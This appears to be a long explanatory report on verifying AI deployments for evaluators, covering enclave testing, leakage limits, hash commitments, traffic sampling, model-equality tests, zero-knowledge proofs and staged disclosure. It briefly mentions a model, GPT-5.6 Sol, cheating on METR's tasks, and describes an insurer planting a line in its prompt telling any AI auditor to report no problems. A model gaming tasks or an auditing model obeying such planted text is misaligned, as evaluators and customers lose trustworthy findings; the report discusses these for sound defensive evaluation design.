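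AVERI's test of Gemini ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 chip. OpenMined's PySyft software handled code submission and approval. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method.

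Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's earlier measurements rather than the pilot. The main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues don't report the length of the delay or the number of prompts.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the design does. Rebuilding the model's code entirely from open-source operations proved too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that it couldn't inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google, but it relied on Google to run the machine, supply the uninspected code, and sign and verify the attestation through its own services.

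This was reasonable for a pilot, and the participants openly described these weaknesses. An evaluator with grounds for suspicion shouldn't accept the same terms. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so outsiders would also want someone unconnected with the project to examine the setup. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work, though AVERI accepts free API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

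Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for highly sensitive evaluations, such as cybersecurity evaluations or those run by government bodies. The pilot was simpler than many of these would be. It tested a model that answered prompts, not an agent with tools, and Google's secrets were the model's weights and the code that runs it.

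A deployment configuration is harder to protect than a model's weights. An answer about self-harm reveals almost nothing about the weights, but an answer from the claims assistant can repeat its system prompt word for word. If only the evaluator can read the questions and answers, as in the pilot, the insurer can't tell whether the evaluator asked for the prompt.

### How much the results can reveal

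Tlaie and Farrell distinguish between input privacy, where neither side can see what the other puts in, and output privacy, where nobody can work out the inputs from the results. They consider enclaves the most promising way to provide input privacy. An enclave doesn't provide output privacy by itself, so the two sides also have to limit what the results reveal.

Suppose the enclave runs 200 tests and releases only a pass or fail for each. Each result carries at most one bit of information, so together they carry at most 200 bits. English text holds roughly one bit per character, because much of it is predictable from what comes before, so the insurer's 8,000-character prompt holds about 8,000 bits. The results can therefore reveal at most about 2.5% of the prompt.

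In the notation of information theory, with *S* for the secret prompt and *R* for the results,

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) ≤ log₂(2²⁰⁰) = 200 bits.

*H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the results before anyone sees them, and *I*(*S*; *R*) is how much the results reduce uncertainty about the prompt. A rival who knew nothing about the prompt beforehand and then saw every result would still lack about 7,800 bits of information about it on average.

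This limit holds even if the evaluator cheats. Its hidden grading code could ignore the tests and use each pass or fail result to leak one bit of the prompt, but the evaluator would still learn only 200 bits, and honest tests should reveal much less.

However, a cheat could choose the most valuable 2.5%. The 200 bits are enough for about 200 characters of text, which might describe two or three signs of fraud. The calculation also assumes that the rival starts with no knowledge of the prompt. If prompt extraction had already given it 90% of the prompt's information, 200 bits could supply a quarter of the rest.

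| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | Share of an 8,000-bit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One overall pass or fail | 1 bit | About 0.01% |
| The number of passes out of 200 | About 7.7 bits | About 0.1% |
| 200 separate passes or fails | 200 bits | 2.5% |
| 200 passes or fails every week for a year | 10,400 bits | Potentially all of it |
| 200 answers of 1,000 characters each | More than 1 million bits | Potentially all of it, many times over |

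Releasing only the total number of passes leaks very little, because there are 201 possible totals. But the evaluator then can't tell which tests failed, and a total of 190 could mean ten trivial faults or ten improper payments. If each run releases separate results for every test, the limit reaches 8,000 bits after 40 runs and no longer protects anything. The agreement should therefore cap the total number of bits over all runs.

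Free-text answers make the limit useless much faster. In the table's example, the answers contain 200,000 characters, enough for 25 copies of the prompt. Hidden code could also encode the prompt as meaningless characters or odd word choices, which a filter looking for the prompt's exact words would miss. Text that uses all 95 standard printable characters can carry up to about 6.6 bits per character, far more than ordinary English does.

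Even pass-or-fail tests can leak extra information if the evaluator sees anything besides the results. Hidden code could send more bits by making some tests run slowly or by producing particular error messages. To prevent this, the enclave could release all results together at a fixed time and count every error as a fail.

### A model that reads the secret

Judging whether the assistant's advice was unlawful requires reading its answers. In a proposal known as the "auditor in a box", an open-source language model does this inside the enclave and reports only agreed types of findings. The same model could read the insurer's prompt.

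The two parties first sign a plan that lists the inputs, each step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either an instruction to the model or a short program. The last step can be a simple program that outputs only yes or no, which limits the leak to one bit per run regardless of how the model behaves.

A model can answer questions that a keyword search can't. Suppose one of the insurer's fraud signs is that the customer recently exchanged a foreign driving licence. A search for "nationality" would miss this, but a model could flag it as a possible stand-in for nationality. If the model answered yes or no for each of 20 fraud signs, the evaluator would learn 20 bits without seeing the list.

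The model will sometimes be wrong. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent sign, independently, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 innocent signs. The proposal therefore lets the insurer appeal a flag. The insurer could correct a typing error that misled the model, or suggest another question whose answer would clear up the misunderstanding. The enclave would check this evidence too. An insurer might abuse appeals by rewording a bad rule until the flag disappeared, so a public log would record every attempt.

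The insurer could also try to fool the model, for instance by adding a line to its prompt that tells any auditor to report no problems. Because the model is open source, the insurer could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. Choosing at random among several models could make this harder, since the same line would have to fool all of them.

A prototype already runs simple plans on real enclave hardware. In one example, an AI company learns what share of a user's chats were about work and what share were personal, but nothing else about the chats. The prototype isn't ready for real secrets, because its demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and no one trying to break it has tested it. Under the proposal, human evaluators would still choose the questions and regularly check that the automated audit covers the company's live systems.

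### Access to a model's internals

Some evaluators want to look inside the model as well as at its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, lists problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect. These include abilities the model doesn't show, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge the developer hasn't fully removed.

The paper proposes an architecture with three main parts. Enclave hardware protects the secrets during the test. A standard interface gives the evaluator measurements of the model's internal activity without revealing the weights. A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave, and therefore how much anyone could reconstruct from the output. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

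According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. Controlling what information leaves the enclave may be especially difficult. A large model represents each fragment of text as thousands of numbers, so raw measurements of how it processes one sentence could carry far more information than 200 pass-or-fail results. Evaluators would probably have to accept summaries, such as whether a small detection program had found signs of a hidden ability.

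Tlaie and Farrell were more cautious in 2025, preferring on-site work for deep access and doubting that enclaves could yet handle large models. The Gemini pilot only partly removes that doubt, because its model fit on one chip. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to need encrypted clusters of many machines and name this as their next milestone. This kind of access would matter less to the insurer, whose secrets are mostly in its prompt and code.

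### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several attacks showing that people with physical access to a machine could attack its enclaves in practice. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on systems with an older type of memory. In October, TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended these attacks to newer server memory. The attacker inserts a device between the memory and the rest of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognize repetitions. Fixing this requires changes to the chips.

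The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key could sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer, and the insurer would then send its tool code to that unprotected machine. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection for AI chips. The Gemini pilot relied on the Intel and NVIDIA technologies that TEE.fail undermines. In October 2025, there was no sign that criminals were using the attack.

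AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for such attacks, because physical attacks are out of scope for what its products are meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also states that they are out of scope.

This is easier to defend for machines in guarded data centres, which *TEE Anchor* considers more resistant. But guards don't protect an evaluator from the company that employs them, which in the Gemini pilot was Google. An insurer and its evaluator should rent a machine from a cloud company with no stake in the result. They also need evidence of where the machine is, because someone with a stolen key could make a computer anywhere look genuine.

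Other attacks require only control of the software. Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, a flaw in AMD systems that could let a malicious cloud host read an enclave's memory and forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. Researchers also found an attack, TDXRay, in which a malicious host could infer sensitive data from how programs in an Intel enclave use memory. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), states that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this.

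Few of the insurer's rivals would go to that much trouble to get a list of fraud signs, since hiring one of its employees would be simpler. A foreign government that wanted a leading developer's weights might well try. Enclaves may therefore be secure enough for many ordinary deployers before they are secure enough for the companies that have tested them.

### Tools and services outside the enclave

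The insurer's more basic problem is that it can't put its whole product into an enclave on its own, because it rents its model. The developer would have to load the weights and join the agreement. If the assistant instead called the developer's API from inside the enclave, the developer could read every test. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its tests from the insurer might accept that.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a deployer in a similar position. A funding agency uses AI to help assess grant applications and wants to hide its scoring rules from applicants so they can't tailor their proposals to them. If the agency rents the model, the provider may want to protect the weights, and the agency may want to hide its rules from the provider too. According to the paper, earlier research on private AI computing concentrated on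 two parties, the user and the provider, and doesn't handle this combination of secrets well.

Tools that depend on other systems are even harder to include. The insurer would need the supplier's agreement to load the repair-price database, and the older claims system might be impractical to move. The insurer could load a stand-in, but the attestation would show only that the stand-in ran, not that it behaved like the real system.

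Even with payments turned off, connecting the enclave to the real system would also let the insurer learn what the evaluator was testing, which would defeat much of the enclave's purpose. When the assistant opened a claim file, it would send details of the evaluator's invented claim to the insurer's computers.

An enclave is therefore a poor way to check whether the assistant can make unapproved payments, and the evaluator would learn more by reading the tool code in the insurer's office. An enclave is much better suited to tests of equal treatment, which need the model, the prompt, the output classifier, the retry loop and some invented records. The insurer also has an obvious reason to want the questions for these tests in advance.

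### Testing without knowing what to look for

Evaluators often find faults by following up on something odd, which is hard when every new program needs approval. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an earlier project that illustrates the difficulty. An evaluator searched more than 200,000 private training documents for three biological agents without reading the documents. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data of the same form, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, reviewed the program before running it on the real documents.

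The search for "influenza" found 57% of the relevant documents, and only 21% of the documents it returned were relevant. Closer inspection showed that many of the missed documents concerned products and laboratory reagents. But the evaluator received only a summary, so it couldn't have discovered this alone. OpenMined concluded that evaluators need to measure how well their methods work before using them on hidden data.

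Each improvement to such a search would require another review. At two working days per review, 30 rounds of follow-up would take about three months. An evaluator with a test interface might answer the same questions in an afternoon.

Restricting the results can also hide the most important finding. If METR had received only a pass or fail for each of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, the model's successful cheating would have looked like real ability.

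The insurer and its evaluator could reduce these problems by exploring through an ordinary test interface first and saving the secret questions for the enclave. They could also approve one reusable testing program that accepts any set of invented claims and returns only yes or no for each. The evaluator could then change the claims without getting new approval. The program would stop when its results totaled the agreed number of bits.

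## Checking that the tested configuration is the deployed one

An enclave test, like any other, covers only the configuration that the insurer submits. Customers may get a different one because the insurer cheats, but routine changes would more often be the cause. If someone edits the prompt after a complaint, or the developer updates the rented model, the evaluator's report describes an assistant that customers no longer use.

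### Llama 4 on LMArena

The best-known mismatch involved Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. The website LMArena shows people answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model that differed from the one it released to developers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

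LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the model's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then scored the released version, and AiNews reported that it did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena has since changed its policies. It could also require each company to submit a fingerprint of the model's files, so that anyone who downloaded the released version could check whether it matched. But LMArena would need a way to check that the fingerprint belonged to the model answering its users.

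### Committing to a configuration

A hash commitment is a published fingerprint of a file that lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed. Before the test, the insurer would compute

*c* = *H*(configuration, salt),

where *H* is a hash function and the salt is a long random number. The insurer publishes *c* and keeps the configuration and the salt secret. If someone later questions what it submitted, it shows both to the evaluator, who computes the hash again. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find another file with the same fingerprint, so a match shows that this is the original configuration.

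Without the salt, a rival could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash. If the insurer committed only to its temperature setting, and the possible values ran from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, a rival could hash all 21 values and see which one matched. Guessing a whole prompt is much harder, but a rival who had extracted a copy could hash it and learn whether every character was right. Adding a salt prevents such checks because the rival would have to guess the salt too.

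If the insurer publishes a single hash of the whole configuration, it must reveal the whole configuration for anyone to check any part against that hash. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, lets the insurer reveal a single part. Suppose the insurer divides its files into eight parts: the system prompt, the six tool definitions and a file of settings. It hashes each part with its own salt to get *L*₁ to *L*₈. It then hashes these in pairs to get four hashes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get the root, which it publishes.

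To show the evaluator only the definition of the tool that opens claim files, which is part 3, the insurer hands over that definition, its salt and three hashes: *L*₄, *H*(*L*₁, *L*₂) and *H*(*H*(*L*₅, *L*₆), *H*(*L*₇, *L*₈)). The evaluator computes *L*₃ and works up to the root:

root = *H*(*H*(*H*(*L*₁, *L*₂), *H*(*L*₃, *L*₄)), *H*(*H*(*L*₅, *L*₆), *H*(*L*₇, *L*₈))).

If the result matches the published root, the definition was in the committed configuration. The other seven parts stay hidden. A configuration with 1,000 files would need only ten extra hashes instead of three, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it.

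The tree doesn't prove that the insurer included everything. The insurer could leave out a seventh tool, and the evaluator's check would still succeed. The evaluator therefore needs an outline of the whole configuration and some way to compare it with the running product. The insurer's tree also can't include the developer's hidden tool instructions or classifiers, so the developer would have to publish its own commitment to those.

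Most importantly, a commitment has the same gap as remote attestation: the insurer could commit to one prompt and use another for its customers.

### Sampling live traffic

An evaluator can check live traffic by choosing customers' answers at random and examining how the assistant produced them. Suppose a share *q* of answers comes from some other configuration, and examining an answer always reveals this. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 failed payment attempts, the chance of catching at least one bad answer among *k* random ones is

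1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Share of traffic on another configuration | Samples for a 95% chance of catching it | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the insurer's total number of conversations, as long as that total is large. A check of 59 answers works about as well for a million conversations as for ten thousand.

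The evaluator has to choose which answers to check after customers receive them, and draw them from all of the insurer's traffic. If it sends its own questions from a known account, the insurer can give that account the approved configuration every time, and the evaluator won't detect the switch however many samples it takes. An overall sample can also miss a small route. If customers on a partner's website make up 1% of traffic and all get an old prompt, a random sample of 59 answers has only a 45% chance of including one of theirs. The evaluator would do better to sample each route separately.

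Reading an answer isn't enough to tell which prompt produced it, because either prompt could produce the same sentence. The insurer could record what it sent to the model for each answer, but a dishonest insurer could falsify the records. The developer is a better source, because it receives the insurer's system prompt with every request. For each of the 59 answers, it could hash the prompt it received, using a salt from the insurer, and tell the evaluator whether the result matched the commitment. The evaluator wouldn't see the prompt, and the developer would learn nothing new.

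This check works only if the developer keeps the requests long enough and agrees to help. The evaluator should start from the answers customers received rather than the developer's records, because the insurer might be sending some questions to another company's model, and those answers would have no matching record. The insurer would also have to keep customer details out of the committed prompt, since inserting a name would change the hash.

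A mismatch can occur without bad faith, because companies often try a new version on a small share of customers before releasing it to everyone. The insurer should tell the evaluator about such trials in advance and provide the fingerprints of both versions.

### Comparing the answers

If the developer won't help, the evaluator can compare the live assistant's answers with those of the approved test copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The evaluator asks both systems the same questions many times. It then measures whether answers from the same system resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other one:

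*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the test copy, *y* and *y*′ are two from the live assistant, and E means the average. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both systems produce answers with the same probabilities, *D* differs from zero only by chance. The evaluator raises an alarm if *D* is above the level that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time.

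Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed to save computing or altered to add a hidden watermark. With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In a harder version that compared characters, it detected every swap between different model families, but only about three quarters of some swaps within the Llama family.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Testing each one cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the models Meta had released. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would explain only one or two.

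Levin and colleagues proposed a similar test for system prompts, called prompt membership inference. It compares a product's answers with those the same model gives under a known prompt, to judge whether the product is using that prompt. The insurer's evaluator could use it without reading the prompt if the insurer ran the approved copy behind a test interface.

These tests detect a difference but don't identify its cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them, so a test against one reference setup can wrongly report such choices as a swapped model. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know only which model is running. It matters less to the insurer's evaluator, because a changed prompt or temperature is also a departure from the approved configuration. However,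 the evaluator does need matching customer records in both systems, or the test will flag differences between the customers.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the questions the evaluator asked. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research in which providers escaped detection by substituting models at random or by evading benchmarks.

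Random substitution is particularly effective against the test by Gao and colleagues. Mixing a share *q* of another system's answers into the live traffic moves the traffic only that fraction of the way towards the other system. Because *D* is a squared distance, it is multiplied by *q*². At *q* = 5%, *D* falls to 1/400 of its full size, and the evaluator needs roughly 400 times as many answers to detect the substitution. The 250 answers in the original experiment would become 100,000, compared with 59 if the developer can check each one.

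Later tests do better by choosing their questions carefully. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of what a model knows, where models differ most. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases where a provider swapped the model on 15% of requests. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 17% would raise no false alarms in 16 comparisons 5% of the time.

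An evaluator with the model's weights can run a much better check. *TOPLOC* makes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity while it answers, and anyone with the weights can rerun the request and compare the result with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The insurer's evaluator won't have the weights, so the developer would have to run this check too.

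### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the developer's word. It lets the developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, and each proof would show that those weights produced a particular answer to a particular request.

The evaluator can check the proof with much less work than rerunning the model. Most of the model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check that *AB* = *C* for three large matrices, the evaluator can pick a random list of numbers *r* and check whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Modern proofs use more elaborate random checks that cover every step of the computation and hide the numbers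 from the evaluator.

Early systems applied this idea to audits instead of everyday use. ZkAudit, a research system from 2024, let a company commit to its training data and weights and then prove its answers to an auditor's questions about them. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used similar proofs to let others check a company's published benchmark score without the weights. The computation required was the main obstacle to using these proofs on large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, a figure based on a 2024 system.

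That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which sharply reduced the computation needed to produce proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The test used the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

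A 72-fold overhead is far too high for proving the answer to every customer's question, but an evaluator doesn't need that. FlashProve produces proofs after the reply has gone out. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) puts the time for a batch of 24 proofs at about 223 seconds on one H100 chip, so the developer could prove 59 randomly chosen answers in about 11 minutes. The overhead would then matter much less than the limits on what the proofs cover.

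Those limits are considerable. By default, FlashProve checks a single token of the reply. It can check every token, but Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that it doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. It can handle requests of up to 1,024 tokens, but the insurer's 8,000-character prompt alone would take up roughly 2,000.

FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use rounded decimals. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest developer might therefore be unable to prove an answer that its ordinary system gave. Anthropic verified the protocol's security with the proof checker Lean, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the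 running code all agree.

Two independent systems followed within weeks and took different approaches to these problems.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | One token by default, or every token; no random sampling | Every token, random sampling and the stopping rule | Random pieces of the computation, plus committed hidden prompts and sampling rules |
| Secrecy | Hides the weights but not the model's design | Can leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs | Designed to hide weights, hidden prompts and reasoning; the secrecy proof for its fast version is unfinished |
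| Largest full test | 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | About 32 billion parameters, 16,384 tokens | Mainly 0.6 billion parameters |
| Cost | 72 to 94 times running the model | 41 to 50 times running the model | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof in the main test |

Sable could handle the insurer's prompt and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but it suits models whose weights are already public. It also requires the company to serve a whole-number version of the model, which can change the product. On one test, this version's most likely token matched the usual 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, although its scores on two standard benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points.

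*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids replacing the model by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding errors. Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. Even 315 is far more than the simple sampling formula gives. The computer draws the samples without a human evaluator, so a dishonest company could retry in private until it got a lucky draw.

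### What the proofs leave out

A zero-knowledge proof gives assurance only about what *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls "a precisely specified computation". For FlashProve, that computation is the model producing an answer to a given input. The insurer's prompt is part of the input, so the evaluator would have to read it to check the proof. The check would show whether the developer ran the right model, but not whether the insurer normally sends that prompt.

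FlashProve-Next covers more of the configuration. Its commitment includes the developer's hidden prompts, tool templates, and the rules for choosing and stopping text. But the insurer's prompt reaches the developer as part of the request, so the evaluator again has to see the request. The system doesn't prove that a tool returned true information, and Song leaves external classifiers to a later version.

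None of the three systems covers the insurer's own scaffold. A proof could show that the model wrote a draft correctly even if the output classifier skipped its check or the retry loop discarded the draft. It couldn't show that opening a claim file triggers a payment in the older claims system. The insurer and its evaluator would still need the tool code, the approval records and random checks of live traffic.

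Proofs may become useful to deployers even while they cover only the model, because that is the part an insurer can least easily check itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought it both technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then tell when a developer had changed the model and invalidated earlier results.

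### When to test again

An evaluator who learns that a configuration has changed still has to decide whether to repeat the evaluation. The insurer might edit its prompt every week, mostly in ways that don't matter to the evaluation. The evaluator can use the Merkle tree to narrow down the change, provided the insurer keeps the same salt for each unchanged part. If only the prompt's hash has changed, the evaluator knows that the change is in the prompt and not in any of the six tool definitions.

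Some changes should trigger new tests automatically. The table applies this to the four claims about the insurance assistant.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of it | Refusals and equal treatment, including on the second model |
| Coverage rules or fraud signs | Equal treatment, and refusals if the new text affects them |
| Tone or greeting | A short set of standard questions |
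| Tool code, permissions or a connected system | Whether any tool can pay out unapproved sums |
| Output classifier, retry loop or routing | Refusals, equal treatment and whether safeguards cover all traffic |
| New app, website or partner | Whether safeguards cover all traffic |

Changes to connected systems are easy to overlook. If the insurer raised the automatic payment limit in its older claims system from €200 to €2,000, the assistant's configuration would stay the same and every fingerprint would still match. The insurer therefore has to report changes to any system the assistant's tools can reach.

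Nobody tells the insurer about other changes, such as when the developer adjusts its hidden instructions, so regular tests are needed to catch them. If such a change is equally likely on any day and the next test always catches it, customers are exposed on average for half the interval between tests. At 2,000 claims a week, about 13,000 claims would be affected with tests every three months, and about 1,000 with weekly tests.

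Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. The evaluator could repeat the test with new questions after each alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm, which would cut the expected number of false alarms from 2.6 a year to about one every eight years. The evaluator should also compare the assistant with the version it originally approved, not with last week's, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

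The insurer might sensibly have a cheap automatic test every week, a targeted evaluation after any change in the table, and a full evaluation every year. A leading developer releasing a much more capable model would need to do more. But the rules shouldn't make every repair expensive. If the insurer had to pay for a full evaluation before deploying a fix for the €200 payment fault, it would have a reason to leave the fault in place. It should be able to make urgent repairs immediately, provided it tells the evaluator the same day and has the affected part tested afterwards.

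## Staged disclosure to evaluators, regulators and the public

The report from the insurer's evaluator will have readers with very different needs. The insurer's directors need to know exactly how the assistant can pay out money without approval, but a fraudster could use the same details. Customers mostly want to know whether the assistant works as promised and whether anyone independent has checked.

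Staged disclosure gives evaluators, regulators and the public different amounts of information at different times. Brundage and colleagues propose it for audits of leading developers. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summarized or redacted version. A company can also release the redacted passages later, once the information in them has lost its value.

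### What each reader would get from the insurer

| Reader | When | What they get | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Before testing starts | System prompt, tool definitions, routing rules and logs; tool code in the insurer's office | The supplier's price database; customers' names |
| Directors on the insurer's risk committee | As soon as the report is final, or at once for a serious fault | The full report, including the €200 threshold | The evaluator's unpublished test questions |
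| Insurance supervisor | The same day | The full report; the prompt and tool code if it asks | The evaluator's unpublished test questions |
| Model's developer | The same day | Findings about its own model and classifiers | The fraud signs and tool code |
| Public | After the repair, and within 30 days in any case | Conclusions, the conditions of access, and a description of each redaction | The fraud signs, the tool code and any threshold still in use |
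| Public, later | When a particular secret has lost its value | The redacted passages that concern it | Customer records and the supplier's data |

The full report should go to directors who don't run the assistant, because the manager who built it has the most to lose from a bad finding. These directors don't need the files behind the report. With the earlier invented figures, the chance of a leak is 6.9% when one evaluator holds a copy of the tool code. It would rise to 10.6% if the risk committee and the supervisor each took a copy too, with the same 2% chance of leaking it.

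If the €200 fault is still there on day 30, the public report would appear anyway, without the amount.

Secrets lose their value at different speeds. If a secret is worth *V*₀ today and loses half its remaining value every *h* years, its value after *t* years is

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

In the earlier example, a leak of the system prompt would cost €200,000 and a leak of the tool code €1 million. If the prompt's value halves every six months because the insurer keeps rewriting it, a two-year-old prompt is worth €12,500. If the tool code's value halves every two years, it takes nearly 13 years to fall to €12,500. The insurer could reasonably promise to release prompts after two years, but not tool code of the same age.

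The payment threshold doesn't follow this curve. It is dangerous until the insurer repairs the fault and worth almost nothing afterwards, so the insurer can release it as soon as the evaluator has tested the repair. Fraud signs are harder to handle because a new list usually keeps most of the old ones. The insurer should release only the signs it has stopped using, because it can't undo the publication of a trade secret.

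A hash commitment can make the later release trustworthy. The insurer would publish a salted hash of each passage it removed, alongside the redacted report. When it eventually released a passage with its salt, anyone could confirm that neither the insurer nor the evaluator had changed the text since the hash was published.

### METR's eleven weeks of access at Anthropic

The most instructive recent case of redaction is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The assessment did not concern system prompts, but it was a hard test of whether an evaluator can report on evidence that the public may not see, because it involved some of the company's most valuable secrets.

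Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

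*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. One of the most useful things it learned was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it did, which would be impossible from public launches alone.

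Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

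When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help rival developers speed up their work.

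METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It did so in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

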